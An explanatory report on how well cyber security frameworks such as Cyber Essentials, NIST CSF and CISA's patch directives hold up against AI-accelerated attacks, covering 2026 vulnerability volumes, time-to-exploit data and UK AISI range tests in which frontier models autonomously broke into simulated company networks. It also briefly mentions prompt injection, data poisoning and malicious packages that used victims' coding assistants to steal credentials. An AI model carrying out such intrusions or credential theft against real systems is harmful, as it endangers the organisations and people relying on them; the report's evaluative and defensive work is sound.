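# Cyber security frameworks and their adequacy against attacks by frontier AI

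## What security frameworks require and what speed of attack they assume

A cyber security framework is a published set of security measures or goals that organisations follow by choice, by contract or because the law requires it. A small firm with no security staff can use one as a to-do list, and a bank can use one to show a regulator, insurer or customer that it takes reasonable care. The best-known frameworks were developed when finding a flaw in a program and turning it into an attack usually took skilled people days or weeks. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time, can now do much of that work cheaply and in hours. Whether a framework is still adequate therefore depends partly on the speed of attack it assumes, which readers mostly have to infer from its deadlines.

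### Kinds of framework

Some frameworks are prescriptive, meaning they name specific measures and often set deadlines. The UK's Cyber Essentials is a short example. The current edition, *Cyber Essentials* (2026) by the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), groups its requirements under five headings: firewalls, secure configuration, security updates, user access and malware protection. The requirements are specific enough that an assessor can answer most items with a yes or a no. For example, a password used on its own must have at least 12 characters, or 8 if the system blocks common passwords. Australia's Essential Eight, which a newer framework is replacing, lists eight technical measures. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's standard, is much longer, and card companies impose it by contract on businesses that handle card data.

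The Cybersecurity Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is outcome-based, meaning it states results and lets each organisation choose how to achieve them. In version 2.0, NIST (2024) groups these results under six functions (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond, recover) and describes them as "not a checklist of actions to perform". An organisation records which results it achieves now and which it wants to achieve, then works to close the gap. The framework sets no deadlines. Its detect and recover functions call for "timely" discovery of attacks and "timely" restoration, but each organisation decides what timely means.

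ISO 27001, an international standard, describes a management system in which an organisation assesses its own risks, chooses measures to match and records how it runs them. An outside auditor checks the system and issues a certificate. In principle, one certified company could install a fix in two days and another could take two months to install the same fix, each following its own documented policy.

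Governments can also make security measures mandatory. In June, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to fix vulnerabilities within deadlines that depend on risk, the shortest of which is three days (CISA, 2026). Laws for a single sector can regulate more of how a business runs. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, for instance, requires banks and insurers to manage their technology risks, test their systems and report serious incidents. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, sets no requirements, but defenders use it to check whether their measures cover each method.

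These kinds overlap. NIST notes that governments can mandate its voluntary framework. In *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein expects CISA's order to reach private contractors through changes to their government contracts. It also warns that companies may mistake the order's timelines for a schedule that everyone should follow.

### From discovery to fix

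A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its set-up that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the response to vulnerabilities, divides defenders' work into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and prioritisation, remediation, public awareness, and deployment.

Coordinated disclosure usually starts when a researcher finds a flaw and reports it to the vendor, the company that makes the product. If they need help, a coordinator such as CERT/CC mediates. An analyst checks that the report is accurate and prioritises it against other reports. The vendor develops and tests a remedy, ideally a software patch, and then the vendor or the coordinator publishes the flaw together with the remedy. By then the flaw normally has a CVE number, from the public numbering system for known vulnerabilities,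 and a CVSS score, which rates its intrinsic severity from 0 to 10. The deployer, the organisation that runs the product, then has to install the remedy. The diagram in CERT/CC's *CVD in a Nutshell* also has lines from the deployer to the researcher and the coordinator, so some deployers may hear of a flaw before the public does.

A patch deadline, the longest time a framework allows for installing a fix, covers only this last phase. An organisation following the framework usually cannot control how long the other five phases take.

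Some attackers exploit a vulnerability before the vendor has issued a fix, in which case it is called a zero-day. Others wait until the vulnerability is published, because the notice shows them where to look and they can compare the patched program with the old one to see what the vendor changed. CISA warns that AI may further shorten the time between a patch's release and the first attack. Analysts track the time to exploit, which is the time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known use in an attack. It is negative if the attack came first.

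CERT/CC points out that the phases of the defenders' response can also happen out of order or repeat, for example when each company that receives a report has to validate it afresh. Faster discovery of flaws would lengthen the queue of reports waiting for validation. CPO Magazine says public bodies and companies are considering major overhauls of how they report and fix flaws, because they expect attackers with AI tools to find flaws at "machine speed".

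### Where time enters

The patch deadline is the most visible time limit in a security framework, and NCSC is unusually open about how it chose one. It calls 14 days a reasonable period for installing fixes to serious flaws because a longer period would be a serious security risk and a shorter one "may not be practical". Faster attacks increase the risk of waiting but don't change how quickly organisations can install fixes.

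Frameworks also set other time intervals that are easier to miss. A framework may require a scan for weaknesses every three months and a test by hired attackers every year, so a weakness that appears the day after a scan can go undetected for three months. CISA has federal agencies confirm their lists of internet-facing addresses and domain names quarterly. A Cyber Essentials certificate lasts a year. IASME's *Important Update* (2026), a notice from the company that runs the scheme for NCSC, describes an annual revision of the scheme's text to keep up with evolving threats. If attackers change their methods in May, the text may not address the change until the following April.

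Frameworks also set reporting deadlines, which give a bank, for example, hours or days to inform its supervisor of a serious incident. The report may help later victims, but only if the attacker moves from one victim to the next slowly enough for a warning to arrive first.

The speed of security frameworks also depends on how quickly people act. NCSC requires an authorised person to approve and document every firewall rule that lets traffic in, along with the business reason for it. This is a sensible guard against careless openings, though it can only move as fast as office work. That pace is more worrying when responding to an attack. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that some of the more than 400 participants at a NIST workshop warned that automated attacks may unfold faster than human responders can react. NIST plans to revise its main guide to incident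 response, but the revision centres on incidents that involve AI systems.

Some measures slow the attacker down instead. Cyber Essentials lists a limit of 10 password attempts in 5 minutes as one way to stop guessing. This allows at most 2,880 attempts a day on one account, however fast the attacker's software runs. A second login factor or a blocked network connection likewise depends little on how quickly anyone reacts. Faster attacks therefore weaken some parts of a framework more than others, especially those that rely on someone finishing a task before the attacker arrives.

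### Exposure time, with numbers

Exposure time is how long a system can be attacked through a known vulnerability because no fix or workaround is in place. Suppose a vendor publishes a flaw and its patch on day 0, and a working exploit appears on day 2. An organisation that patches at the end of a 14-day deadline is exposed for 12 days, from day 2 to day 14. With a 3-day deadline, it would be exposed for 1 day. The exposure a deadline permits is the deadline minus the day the exploit appears, or zero if the exploit appears after the deadline.

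| Exploit appears | Fix installed on day 0 | 3-day deadline | 14-day deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days after the fix | 0 days | 0 days | 4 days |
| 2 days after the fix | 0 days | 1 day | 12 days |
| 5 days before the fix | 5 days | 8 days | 19 days |

These are worst cases, because an organisation may patch sooner than it must and attackers do not reach every unpatched system. The table shows why a 14-day deadline could seem adequate when exploits took weeks but inadequate when they take two days. If exploits appeared within hours of the patch, even a 3-day deadline would allow almost three days of exposure.

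In the bottom row, five of the days pass before any fix exists, so no patch deadline can remove them. The Wiley Rein alert makes this point about CISA's order, whose three-day limit assumes that a patch or other mitigation is available. The alert adds that the guidance does not cover flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them in its KEV catalogue, the US list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in attacks. If a three-day deadline began only with the listing, and the listing came on day 6, a flaw with an exploit on day 2 could stay open until day 9, for 7 days instead of 1.

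Before a fix exists, defenders can still limit the damage of a break-in. Suppose an attacker gets into a company's web server through a zero-day. If the server's account has access only to what the server needs, the attacker cannot simply read the payroll. Separating the web server from the accounts department's systems forces the attacker to find another weakness to reach them. Detection gives the company a chance to cut the intruder off, and recovery lets it rebuild from clean copies if detection comes too late. A company that patches late may also have an intruder to deal with, because a patch closes the hole without removing anyone who has already come through it. CISA therefore requires agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an attacker compromised a system before it was patched.

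### Three ways to fall short

A framework has a content gap if an organisation could meet it in full and still be open to a given attack. For example, NCSC highly recommends backups but does not require them for Cyber Essentials, so a company can hold the certificate and have nothing to restore from after an attacker encrypts its data. The scheme also excludes custom-built parts of web applications, although an attacker with a capable AI model can search them for flaws like any other exposed code.

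An adoption gap exists where the required measures would help but organisations do not carry them out, as when a firm has 14 days to install a fix and takes 40. Some rules do more than others to prevent this. CISA's earlier directive on the KEV catalogue set deadlines and made agencies report their progress, but according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*, it did not penalise agencies that missed the deadlines.

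An assurance gap exists when an audit or certificate does not show whether the measures are working now. In Cyber Essentials Plus, the version of the scheme with a technical audit, assessors test a sample of devices. A company that failed could once fix only those devices. *Cyber Essentials 2026*, by the IT supplier Manx Tech Group, explains that since April 2026 assessors draw a new random sample if the first one fails. This makes it much harder to pass through selective repairs, but even an honest pass shows only the state of the devices on the day of the test.

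"Adequate" can mean the absence of any one of these gaps, and people who disagree about frameworks often have different gaps in mind. If attackers enter a certified company through a flaw that has had a patch for two months, a critic can fairly say that the certificate was worthless, and the framework's author can fairly reply that the company broke the rule. The right fix also depends on the gap. A shorter patching deadline narrows a content gap, but it mostly widens the adoption gap for organisations that already miss the longer deadline.

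Outcome-based frameworks are hard to judge by the speed of attack they assume. If an organisation achieved timely detection of every attack, it would be at little risk from a fast one, so the requirements as written have almost no gap. The remaining questions are whether the organisation's definition of "timely" is still right, and whether an auditor would notice if it were not.

### Attacks with AI and attacks on AI

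Much of the writing about "framework gaps" and AI concerns attacks on an organisation's own AI systems, which are a different problem from attacks carried out with AI. Attacks on AI systems include prompt injection, in which someone writes text that makes a chatbot disobey its instructions, and the poisoning of the data from which a model learns. They call for new kinds of security measure because they exploit weaknesses that ordinary software does not have. An attack carried out with AI may have an ordinary target, such as an unpatched mail server whose owner uses no AI. AI changes the attacker's speed, costs and number of simultaneous attempts, even when the weakness is an old one.

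NIST keeps the two apart in a draft supplement to its framework. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, separate securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI. On the last of these they write that speed and scale make countermeasures harder to put in place "within typical timelines", which is close to an official admission that the usual clocks are too slow. The draft was still not final in late 2026: the project page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gave its status as reviewing comments. (SI stands for "super intelligence", the current US administration's term for AI.)

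An article that a partner company contributed to The Hacker News shows how easily attacks on AI systems are confused with attacks that use AI. It argues that NIST's framework, ISO 27001 and similar standards leave organisations open to "AI threats", and offers three main cases. In the first, attackers inserted cryptocurrency-mining code into Ultralytics, a popular AI software library. The second concerns flaws in ChatGPT that exposed users' data. The attackers used AI only in the third case, the malicious Nx software packages of August 2025, which used coding assistants on the victims' machines to search for passwords and keys; 2,349 credentials leaked. Those assistants belonged to the victims, so the case fits both categories. The article's remedies include checks on prompts and tests for poisoned models, but neither would stop an AI-driven attacker from getting in overnight through a company's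 unpatched firewall.

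## How fast software flaws were found, exploited and fixed in 2026

Public records of software flaws are the best evidence on whether a 14-day or 3-day patch deadline is short enough. Frameworks also depend on those records to set priorities. A two-week deadline for companies to fix serious flaws works only if someone has listed the flaws, judged which are serious and noted which products contain them.

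### How the public system works

The CVE Program assigns numbers to software vulnerabilities so that a vendor's notice, a scanner's alert and a government's order can refer to the same flaw. The non-profit MITRE runs the program, largely with US government money, and authorised organisations such as Microsoft, Oracle, GitHub and the security firm VulnCheck issue the numbers.

Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database, which NIST runs, "enrich" each numbered flaw's record with a CVSS score and a standardised list of the product versions that contain the flaw. Security teams use this data to automate their defences, decide what to fix first and comply with federal requirements, according to Help Net Security's *How NIST fumbled management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026).

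A CVSS score reflects factors such as whether an attacker needs a password and how much damage they could do. The basic score doesn't account for whether attackers are using the flaw, or whether a particular company's copy of the program is reachable from the internet. CISA's KEV catalogue lists flaws that attackers are known to have used, but it is incomplete. VulnCheck keeps a longer list and puts real vulnerable machines online as bait to see what attackers try. *VulnCheck State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that attackers used 61 newly exploited flaws against these machines in the first half of 2026, of which only 12 were in CISA's catalogue. A framework deadline that starts when CISA lists a flaw would not yet have started for the other 49.

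### More than 100,000 flaws by mid-November

VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for 2026 by 13 November, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A separate tracker, CVE.ICU, had 97,664 the next day, compared with 48,150 for the whole of 2025. In February, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST) gave a median forecast of about 59,000 for the year, though its range reached almost 118,000, according to Computer Weekly's *CVE volumes may plausibly reach 100,000 this year* (2026). By June, FIRST had raised its forecast to about 66,000. SOCRadar's *CVE trends* (2026) shows that the monthly number of new CVEs rose from 5,814 in April to 10,536 in August.

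Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Software companies' releases support this. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser after a search with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, while an earlier Claude model had found 22, according to Computer Weekly's *UK's NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. The Business Times' *AI finding twice as many cyber flaws in 2026* (2026) reports that Oracle's July update fixed 1,449 flaws, up from 309 a year earlier. Microsoft fixed more than a thousand in November and even more in October, according to Clubic's *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025* (2026).

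Some of the rise in CVEs comes from record-keeping. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) notes that GitHub and VulnCheck have been adding old flaws to the records. Jericho (2026), in *What Do 2025 CVE Numbers Mean*, estimates that at least 4,000 of the CVE numbers issued in 2025 don't stand for distinct flaws. But changes in numbering can't explain why Oracle fixed almost five times as many flaws in the same month's update.

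Many of the new discoveries favour defenders. Google's own staff reported 401 of the 433 flaws fixed in a recent Chrome update, so Google could prepare the fixes before disclosing the flaws.

### The database falls behind

The National Vulnerability Database was falling behind before the surge. Its contract for analysts lapsed in February 2024, and NIST did not have adequate staff again until late November. *Commerce OIG Calls for Changes to NIST Vulnerability Database Management* (Smith, 2026) reports a government audit's finding that the backlog more than doubled, from about 13,000 flaws in June 2024 to over 27,000 eighteen months later. Analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but over 48,000 new ones arrived.

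In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to analyse every flaw listed in its National Vulnerability Database (NVD). Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog* (2026) reports that analysts now prioritise flaws in CISA's catalogue, in software that the federal government uses, and in critical software such as operating systems and browsers. NIST still lists other flaws but marks them "Not Scheduled". It also dropped routine work on the backlog from before March 2026. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that "this is just something we can't keep up with", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026).

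NIST's priorities are reasonable, but they leave gaps. A new flaw in specialised software outside the priority groups may have a CVE number but no standardised product data. A scanner that relies on that data may not alert a company using the software, so the company could miss its patch deadline without knowing the deadline applied. NIST would prioritise the flaw if CISA added it to its catalogue, but CISA does that only after attacks have begun.

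NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity scores. The audit found that nearly 80% of submissions already came with a score, which limits the effect of this change. But users now depend more on scores from the organisations that issue the numbers, some of which are rating flaws in their own products.

NIST asked the public in August how to modernise its vulnerability database for AI-driven research. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek responded in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* by proposing four structural changes to rebuild the wider CVE system.

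### Anthropic's ledger

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026, gives selected companies and researchers access to its strongest models for finding flaws. Its results show that flaws are being found much faster than they are fixed. On 2 November the project's dashboard showed 37,966 findings. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines these as every crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before any checking. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009.

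Anthropic also publishes a ledger of findings that it has reported or plans to report to software maintainers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes Garrity's analysis of the ledger's 7,349 entries. Garrity removed duplicates and withdrawn findings, which left 5,276. The ledger marked 217 of these (about 4%) as fixed and another 4,866 as reported. Anthropic had yet to report the remaining 193.

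On its dashboard, Anthropic (2026) counts 629 of 5,087 reported findings as patched, a higher rate of about 12%. Garrity had already noticed a similar mismatch in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). Even at the higher rate, about seven in eight reported findings had no recorded patch.

That is partly because Anthropic added 4,613 entries between September and November, so maintainers have had little time to deal with most of them. Some reports also need no security fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, analysed 34 of the 45 reports received from Anthropic and found that 19 were not vulnerabilities. Among the findings in the September ledger that both Claude and maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

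Still, every real flaw in this queue is open to attack until someone fixes it, and patch deadlines do not apply during that wait. Garrity also found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, so other people are evidently finding some of the same flaws, and attackers could too.

### Time to exploit

Published estimates of the time to exploit in 2026 range from one day to 80 days because they measure from different starting points and include different flaws.

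| Source of the data | Clock starts at | Result |
|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 (Garrity) | Publication of the CVE | Median of 80 days; 23.43% attacked on or before day 0 |
| CrowdStrike (Cornelißen) | Release of public exploit code | 88% of attacks began within 48 hours |
| Recorded Future (The Business Times) | Not stated | Average of 24 hours in 2026, down from 72 in 2025 |
| CISA, 2021 | Disclosure of the flaw | 42% of known exploited flaws used on day 0 |

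VulnCheck's data is the best documented. It covers the 495 flaws that the firm added to its exploited list in the half-year, and measures the time from each CVE's publication to the earliest evidence of an attack. It leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, and it includes old flaws that attackers have only recently begun to exploit, which raise the median. Only 422 of the 884 flaws that VulnCheck added in 2025 were published that year, according to CyberScoop's *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025*.

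The median time from publication to attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but both figures are too far beyond a 14-day deadline to help much in judging it. Early attacks matter more, and they did not become more common. About 200 flaws were attacked within 31 days of publication, much as in the two previous years, and the share attacked on or before publication day fell from 28.93% to 23.43%. The acceleration therefore seems to have come mostly after the first month, which hurts organisations that patch late.

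About 116 of the 495 flaws (23%) were under attack by the day of publication, so no patch deadline that starts at publication could have prevented the first attacks on them. CISA's 2021 share was higher. The two shares come from different lists, so the difference does not show that attackers have slowed down, but CISA's figure shows that patch deadlines were too long for many exploited flaws well before frontier AI.

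The shorter estimates are narrower in scope. CrowdStrike's figure excludes attacks for which no public exploit code existed and, for the rest, the time before the code appeared. Recorded Future's average is very unlikely to cover the same flaws as VulnCheck's median, and the adviser who gave the figure did not explain how the firm calculated it. The amount of exploit code online is also a poor guide. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) found that VulnCheck most often rejected supposed exploits because they contained no exploit code, and that AI-written fakes are now common for well-known flaws.

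*OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes attacks recorded by VulnCheck's bait machines in November. Attackers began exploiting five flaws in OpenEMR, a medical records program, within 24 hours of the flaws getting CVE numbers. A clinic that took 14 days to patch would have been exposed for about 13. CISA had listed none of OpenEMR's flaws by 4 December. The bait machines also recorded an attempt on a controller for supermarket refrigerators 1 hour and 40 minutes after its flaws appeared in the National Vulnerability Database. The manufacturer no longer issues fixes for that device, so its owners have to take it off the open internet and plan to replace it.

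These two cases are not typical, since VulnCheck published many of the flaws itself and chose which ones to watch. But they show that attackers can exploit a flaw within a few hours, and a company can't know in advance which of its flaws they will target that quickly.

### Repairs

Organisations are slow to fix even the flaws that attackers are known to use. Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time for a full fix rose to 43 days, though that presumably excludes the majority of flaws, which were never fully fixed. CISA officials cite these figures in a blog post quoted in CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way*.

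If an exploit appears two days after the patch, as in the earlier example, an organisation that takes 43 days to install the patch is exposed for 41 days. Meeting a 14-day deadline would cut that to 12 days, so most of the exposure comes from the adoption gap.

A shorter deadline would still help organisations that can meet it. But the Verizon figures are for 2025, before the number of new flaws doubled, and they were already getting worse.

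### The "patch wave"

In spring 2026 Ollie Whitehouse, NCSC's chief technology officer, told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", a rush of software updates. NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026) attributes the patch wave to technical debt, the backlog of problems that builds up when companies put short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Skilled people with AI tools can now find and exploit these old weaknesses quickly and in large numbers. Whitehouse expects this to force vendors to fix years of neglected flaws in a short time, and their customers then have to install the fixes.

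NCSC advises organisations to patch internet-facing systems first, then work inwards. It recommends turning on automatic updates where possible, especially ones that do not interrupt service, and otherwise planning to patch more often. Some old systems will never get a fix and need replacing. Because AI leaves less time to patch, NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) tells organisations to assume that attackers will get in, and to prepare to detect and contain them.

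FIRST's researchers, by contrast, expected the workload of teams that patch live systems to stay steady through 2026. They argued that only a small share of the new flaws needs urgent attention, and that the extra work falls mainly on the people who maintain the code. Firefox's 271 fixes support this argument because they came in one release, so an office had only one update to install. But an organisation with hundreds of products from different vendors receives many separate updates, and may have to test many of them before installing them. NCSC's warning seems more accurate for that organisation, particularly if its updates are not automatic.

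### What severity scores miss

Organisations that can't install every patch at once often start with the flaws that have the highest CVSS scores. This can fail because each score describes a single flaw. Suppose one flaw lets a stranger log in to a company's website as an ordinary customer, and another lets any logged-in customer read a file that holds the administrator's password. Each might get a middling score, but together they let the stranger take control of the site. A company that patches only high-scoring flaws would leave both open.

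Finding weaknesses that can be combined into an attack takes people a lot of trial and error, which AI can do cheaply. Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws* reports that the Dutch government has raised concerns about Claude Mythos's ability to build complete attack chains on its own. The UK AI Security Institute has tested models on simulated company networks, where an attacker has to use one weakness to reach the next.

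Attackers can also exploit a flaw before it has a CVE number. Garrity told Infosecurity Magazine that some flaws had appeared in public notices, and attackers had exploited them, before anyone published a CVE (*Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure*, 2026). A scanner that relies on CVE numbers will not report such a flaw, and a policy that sets deadlines by score has no score to use. Some flaws may never get a number, such as those in the throwaway programs that AI assistants write for a single user.

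Since 26 October, the curl project has taken reports of low- and medium-severity flaws in public so that more people can help assess and fix them. This is sensible, because more than 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below the "high" level. But attackers can now read about those flaws before a fix exists, and a minor flaw may be what they need to complete a larger attack.

### What a steady 1.4% means

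VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and describes this share as stable. A sceptic could conclude that AI has produced many vulnerability reports but little extra danger. Garrity comes close to this view, calling the impact so far real but modest. Of 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI's help, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%, which is about the usual rate. CISA's catalogue showed no rise in exploited flaws by late July.

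Even if the share of flaws that are exploited had held steady at 1.4%, a doubling of total flaws would have doubled the number exploited, from about 670 of the 48,150 flaws in 2025 to about 1,400 of 100,222. The actual increase was smaller because the share fell to 1.4% from 1.9% in the first half of 2025, according to VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026). VulnCheck added 884 flaws to its exploited list in all of 2025 and 1,363 in 2026 by mid-November, a rise of 54%.

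Most of that rise is recent. VulnCheck had listed 495 flaws by the end of June, or about 80 a month. If it counted the same way afterwards, it added 868 in the next four and a half months, or more than 190 a month. The most reassuring evidence, Garrity's half-year report and the flat count in CISA's catalogue, predates most of this increase.

The 1.4% is also an awkward statistic because it is the number of exploited flaws divided by the number of new ones, and many of the exploited flaws are older. Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, does not combine the two counts, partly because more organisations can now issue CVE numbers, which inflates only the count of new flaws. The share also does not show whether attackers used AI. The figure of 14 in 1,061 concerns flaws that researchers found with AI, and attackers may use AI to exploit a flaw that a person found by hand.

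The increase in exploited flaws affects some companies more than others. In the first half of 2026, a third of the extra flaws were in systems for running websites, many of them in add-ons for WordPress, and a company that uses none of these systems can ignore those flaws. A company whose software follows the general trend has roughly 50% more urgent repairs to make than in 2025, and perhaps twice as many since the summer.

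## The UK AI Security Institute's tests on simulated company networks

An attacker who wants a company's research files usually has to exploit several weaknesses in sequence, so records of single flaws only partly show whether AI can carry out a whole attack. The best evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023 that tests frontier models, often before their release. In April 2026, AISI reported that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a weakly defended company for the first time. By November, two models could break into a much better protected simulated company.

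### How a range works

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising or testing attacks. AISI says experts arranged the computers, services and vulnerabilities in its early ranges so that each step of an attack leads to the next. A model starts with network access, a goal and some standard security tools, and works without human help.

AISI previously relied on "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model finds a weakness in one system and retrieves hidden text. Ghanem (2025) explained in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that these puzzles are too simple and unrealistic for judging advanced models and represent defenders' monitoring poorly. A model could be good at every kind of puzzle and still lose track during an attack with dozens of steps.

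AISI's most-used range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and ends with the theft of data from a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the steps are grouped into nine milestones and that a model scores for each one it reaches, so a failed attack can still earn partial credit. Researchers repeat the test several times because a model's performance can vary widely between runs. Each run can use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes.

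AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reached the end. The average is better for comparing models, since it can rise long before any model finishes. Complete runs are better evidence of what a model can do alone, though a human attacker could take over where a model gets stuck.

### The first complete attacks

*Frontier AI Accelerates Cyber Attacks*, a summary of the early results, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, finished 18 of the 32 steps at about £65 a run. Eighteen months earlier, models had made almost no progress on the range. The summary estimates that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole attack; AISI later estimated 20 hours.

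Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the simulated attack on a company network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on Cooling Tower, a range that simulates an attack on industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack the machinery.

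According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon became the second model to finish The Last Ones, which suggested that the gains were not limited to one company's models. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10.

These networks were easy targets because they had no defenders or defensive software, and models were not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. It recommended regular updates, strong access controls, secure configuration and logging, and pointed readers to Cyber Essentials. That advice was reasonable given the evidence available in April, because the problem for a company with weak defences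 is mostly that it hasn't adopted existing measures. The results could not show whether a company that followed the advice would be safe.

### How fast the capability grows

AISI also uses its shorter tests to estimate how quickly models are improving. For each model it calculates a "time horizon", which is how long a human expert would need for tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 16 minutes, for example. AISI then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date to estimate how long the horizon takes to double.

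AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for the time horizon fell from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026. The time horizon would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier rate, and almost sixfold at the later one, between two annual editions of Cyber Essentials. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

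The estimate has several weaknesses. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take a person eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, so the tests can no longer measure its limit. AISI also allows only 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over the years but understates what a model can do with more tokens.

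The general pace is better established than the exact doubling time. The estimate for the period before Mythos stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever single model is left out. Results from METR, a non-profit that measures the same thing for software engineering, imply a doubling time of 4.2 months.

In an open letter that April, the government told business leaders to take the same steps against AI-driven attacks as against traditional ones, including Cyber Essentials. techUK's *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats* reports both this advice and AISI's finding that capabilities were doubling every four months. The advice is compatible with that finding if the recommended measures still work against a much more capable attacker, which AISI partly tested with its next range.

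### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The US security firm SpecterOps helped build it and NCSC helped review its design. Unlike the earlier ranges, it had no planted way in. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

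AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes tests in which models had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in a simulated company's research network. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure problem cut short the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). At the median cost, attacking a hundred such networks would cost about $17,000 in model usage, so money would be little obstacle to a criminal group with access to a comparable model.

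AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools, which it had not seen earlier models do in its previous ranges. This matters for frameworks because many of their measures, such as patch deadlines, deal with weaknesses that are already published. AISI ran the tests without internet access, so the models could not look up published methods.

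### Was the network better protected than frameworks require?

Zero Energy went beyond Cyber Essentials in several respects. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives the fullest account of the network's protections and of what AISI left out.

| Protection | Zero Energy | Cyber Essentials |
|---|---|---|
| Separation inside the network | Separate Windows environments for corporate, management and research systems | Not required |
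| Administrators' work | Dedicated workstation | Separate accounts, but not a separate computer |
| Traffic between internal systems | Signed or encrypted | No general requirement |
| Protection against malware | Automated, on the network's computers | Required |
| Security updates | From before September 2026 | Serious flaws fixed within 14 days |
| Staff who watch for attacks | None | Not required |

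The first three rows suggest that a baseline certificate is not enough. The measures in these rows should make it harder for an intruder to move from one part of a company to another, but two models got through them every time.

But the network would probably have failed the Cyber Essentials requirement on updates. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, when the network's updates were more than two months old. Microsoft had fixed over a thousand flaws in October alone, and a certified company should have installed the serious fixes by then. If the models relied on flaws that those updates fixed, their success is partly evidence of what happens to companies that install updates late. This is possible even when a model works without published methods, since it can discover for itself a flaw that the vendor has already fixed.

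AISI also switched off a group of Windows protections because they did not work well on the range, where virtual machines ran inside other virtual machines. The group included Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of the system. A company that uses Credential Guard would have a defence that Zero Energy lacked.

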